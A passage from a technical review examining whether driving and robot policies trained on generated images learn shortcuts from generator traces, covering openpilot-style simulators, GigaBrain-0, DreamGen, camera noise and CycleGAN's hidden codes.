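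They limited the shortcut by restricting how much information the policy receives about each image. One network, the feature extractor, turns camera images into a list of numbers, and a second network uses these to choose an action. During training, the team adds random noise to the numbers. If $\text{SNR}$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power, each number can carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

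bits. With equal signal and noise, this is half a bit, so 1,400 such numbers would carry 700 bits, roughly the limit that Goff and colleagues set.

The limit alone cannot exclude the shortcut, because encoding the car's drift as one of 16 levels takes only four bits. But Goff and colleagues trained the feature extractor to find lanes, road edges, other vehicles and the car's future path, and froze it while training the second network in the simulator. Because the extractor had little spare capacity, its training would have favored discarding details that did not help with those tasks. They do not report how the policy performed without the limit, so the size of the original problem and the benefit of the limit are unknown.

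They also trained a policy in a simulator based on a diffusion model, which generates each camera frame in response to the policy's actions. The simulator uses Stable Diffusion's VAE, so every frame could contain traces of the decoder. A trace that is the same in every frame cannot indicate how far the car has drifted, although errors that build up from frame to frame might. The table compares this policy with the one from the first simulator and with one trained only on recordings. The lane tests took place in MetaDrive, a conventional graphics simulator.

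| Measure | Recordings only | Shifted recordings | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane, 24 tests | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Changes lane, 20 tests | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| Error in predicted path on real recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of driving time in use on real roads | Not reported | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance in use on real roads | Not reported | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The real-road figures come from 500 users over about two months, with more than 40,000 trips for each policy. They show how often drivers left the system switched on, which is only an indirect measure of steering quality. Still, the policy trained on generated frames steered real cars and passed nearly all the tests in a graphics simulator that lacks the VAE's traces, so it cannot have depended on those traces to stay in its lane.

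This is strong counter-evidence for this policy, but its feature extractor was subject to the same restriction on information, so a policy without that protection might behave differently. The policy trained on generated frames also had the largest error on real recordings. Traces might contribute to that error, but so might practice in returning to the lane. This second explanation is plausible because the policy trained only on recordings had the smallest error and failed most of the driving tests.

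### Robot policies

Robotics studies also report successful transfer to real cameras. In *GigaBrain-0*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a policy that controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. After broad pretraining, they adapted the model to particular tasks using 50 real demonstrations per task and a varying share of generated ones. They tested it on real robots, with five trials per condition.

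In the first test, the robot folded laundry. All 50 real demonstrations showed white garments. The generator redrew these demonstrations with other colours, textures and lighting but kept the robot's movements the same. The test used one white garment and nine with other colours or textures. The policy did poorly without generated demonstrations. Success rose to nearly 70% when half of the training examples were generated, and to over 80% when 75% or 90% were.

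The trace could not have served as a shortcut here, because the real and generated versions of each demonstration had the same actions. The other two tests are more informative because the actions differed. In one, a table-clearing task, the bowls were in the same place in every real demonstration but in many places in the generated ones, which were made by redrawing simulator video. A policy that recognised real images could therefore have learned to reach for the same place whenever an image was real. Such a policy would have succeeded in at most one of the ten layouts tested on the real robot. Instead, success rose above 90% when 75% of the training examples were generated.

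The last test varied the camera position. All the real demonstrations came from one viewpoint, and the generated ones came from many others. When 90% of the training examples were generated, the success rate across nine real viewpoints rose above 80%. A policy that treated every real image as if it came from the original viewpoint would probably have failed in most of these trials too.

These results are the clearest evidence in robotics against a strong shortcut, because the image's source predicted the object or camera position and the policy evidently did not use this correlation. However, pretraining had already included many real demonstrations with varied layouts, which may have made the correlation harder to learn. The policy can also use depth measurements, which locate a bowl without relying on fine detail in the colour image. Ye and colleagues filtered the generated videos for consistency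 and physical plausibility but did not test them for generator traces.

*GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes a successor to GigaBrain-0 pretrained on more than 10,000 hours of data, over 6,000 of them generated. The new model prepared juice successfully in every trial, compared with 90% for GigaBrain-0. The developers adapted it to each task with demonstrations on the target robot, which could have corrected a dependence on generator traces from pretraining. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated data.

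*DreamGen* (2025) compares three policies on real robots when trained with and without generated demonstrations. A video model generates video of a robot performing a task, and a second network estimates the robot's movements from it. Across 19 combinations of policy and task, adding the generated demonstrations raised the success rate in 16, left it the same in two and lowered it in one. On a humanoid robot, the average over four tasks rose from 37% to 46% for GR00T N1 and from 22% to 27% for Diffusion Policy. Many of the other rates are multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten trials each, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

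The only loss was in Diffusion Policy's success at hammering, which fell from 35% to 15%, while GR00T N1's rose from 60% to 65% on the same task. Diffusion Policy could be relying more on traces, or it could be more sensitive to wrong movements in the generated demonstrations. With this method, traces could also affect a policy indirectly, by distorting the second network's estimates of movement. The policy would then learn the wrong actions even if it ignored the traces itself.

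### What differs in real camera images

Real cameras also leave regularities in their images, and a generator may reproduce them badly. The number of photons that a pixel collects varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. The standard deviation is therefore 1% of the average for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average, and 10% for one that collects 100 at night. Electronic noise in the sensor adds to this variation. Demosaicing, which fills in the colours each pixel did not record, then spreads the noise between neighbouring pixels.

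Lenses usually blur and darken the corners of an image more than its centre, and they can leave coloured fringes around bright objects. The camera may then sharpen, denoise and compress the video. A generator trained on recordings can learn to imitate some of these effects. For example, the diffusion models that Corvi and colleagues tested learned to reproduce the JPEG grid. But a generator's imitation may not match the camera in a particular car, especially if the training recordings were compressed and the car's policy receives uncompressed frames.

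In Ren and colleagues' tests on Waymo, generated clips helped the lane network most at night. Its F1 score rose from 0.402 to 0.455 on real night clips and from 0.428 to 0.451 on all clips. If the generator reproduces noise badly, its images should differ most from real ones at night, so the extra night scenes evidently helped more than any mismatch in noise hurt.

Preprocessing does not necessarily remove a decoder's pattern from driving video. Ren and colleagues generated video 1,280 pixels wide and reduced it to 960 for most of their training. That resizing would turn a pattern that repeats every eight pixels into one that repeats every six, which the smaller frames can still contain.

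To check the quality of their simulator, Goff and colleagues encoded and decoded real video with Stable Diffusion's VAE and gave the result to a network that estimates the car's motion and the position of the lanes. The error in forward speed rose by 28%, from 0.46 to 0.59 metres per second, and the error in turning rate by 20%. The error in lane position rose by less than 1%, from 15.9 to 16.0 centimetres.

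This network had apparently trained on ordinary video, so the errors could come from lost detail or from its response to unfamiliar traces. Either way, the result shows that the effect depends greatly on the task. A network can estimate speed from small shifts in detail between frames, and the VAE may lose or alter that detail. The frames were only 128 by 256 pixels, which leaves a latent of 16 by 32 cells. The decoder's pattern could also interfere directly, because it stays at the same pixel positions while the road moves, as the whole scene would if the car were stationary. In that case the network should underestimate speed, but Goff and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not their direction.

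*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) used generated street scenes for testing instead of training. It scored 40 segmentation networks, all trained only on Cityscapes photographs, on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from Cityscapes layouts. These scores correlated with scores on real photographs at 0.85 for night scenes, 0.86 for rain and 0.77 for fog. For night scenes, this was more than twice the correlation for scores on ordinary Cityscapes test photographs.

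The traces evidently did not change the ranking of the networks much. But a correlation would stay just as high if the traces lowered every network's score by the same number of points. The networks had also never trained on generated images, so they could not have learned a shortcut from them.

Mixing in a few real images often helps object detectors trained on synthetic ones. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the real images may correct shortcuts based on artifacts. It leaves the question open, because poor models of the sensor or a different mix of objects could also explain the benefit. The review also describes PASTA, a method that randomly changes the strength of different frequencies in synthetic training images because their high frequencies vary less than those of real images. PASTA greatly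 improved the transfer of object detectors to real images, especially when combined with other random alterations. This suggests that networks can adapt too closely to the spectrum of their training images. However, the review counts computer graphics as synthetic images, so the result is not specific to generator traces.

### Hidden codes in translated images

Developers also use generators to make simulator images look like photographs. One well-known method, CycleGAN, trains two networks together. The first, $F$, translates images from one set into the style of another, and the second, $G$, translates them back. A discriminator for each style checks that the results look right. No matched pairs of images are necessary, because a further loss requires each image to survive the round trip:

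$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

where $x$ comes from the first set and $y$ from the second.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN to translate aerial photographs into street maps and back. They found that the networks can satisfy the cycle-consistency loss by hiding information in the maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the network that translated it back into a photograph restored the dots almost exactly. Increasing the map's contrast revealed faint variations in areas that had looked uniform.

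They then added noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the restored photographs, as did JPEG compression. Noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels had little effect. Most of the hidden information was therefore in faint, high-frequency detail.

Such a code could be more harmful to a downstream model than an ordinary trace, because it depends on what the original image showed. Suppose a network translates simulator images into street photographs and fails to draw a distant pedestrian, but hides enough information in the translated image to restore the pedestrian later. The simulator's labels still include the pedestrian. An object detector trained on the translated image could fit that label only by memorising the image or using the code, which real camera images don't contain.

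The second network can read the code, but a downstream model would have a harder task. CycleGAN trains its two networks together, and Chu and colleagues found that the second became more sensitive to small changes in the map as training went on. A downstream model has only the labels to learn from. The code also may not contain a simple pattern for each object. When the team added a tree to a photograph, the map changed far beyond the tree's position, and adding that change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree.

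How much a network hides also depends on the direction of translation. Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to a difference in variety between the two sets of images, since many photographs can correspond to the same map. A photograph usually has more detail than a simulator image, so a network that turns simulator images into photographs should need to hide less. Adding random noise or compressing the images during training would also disrupt the hidden code, but training on unaltered, lossless images would leave it intact.

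Chu and colleagues did not train a third network on the translated images, so whether a downstream model learns the code remains untested. A developer could test this by adding faint noise to held-out translated images and to real photographs. If accuracy fell sharply only on the translated images, the model would probably be relying on faint detail that the translation added.

*Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) shows that a driving policy can transfer to real roads when its steering labels come only from a simulator. The system learned to steer while learning to translate between simulator and camera images. It drove 3 km between interventions on a real road and also drove on public roads in the United Kingdom. The policy chose its actions from a latent representation shared by both kinds of image, not from the translated images, so the result doesn't show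 whether a policy trained directly on translated images would ignore a hidden code in them.
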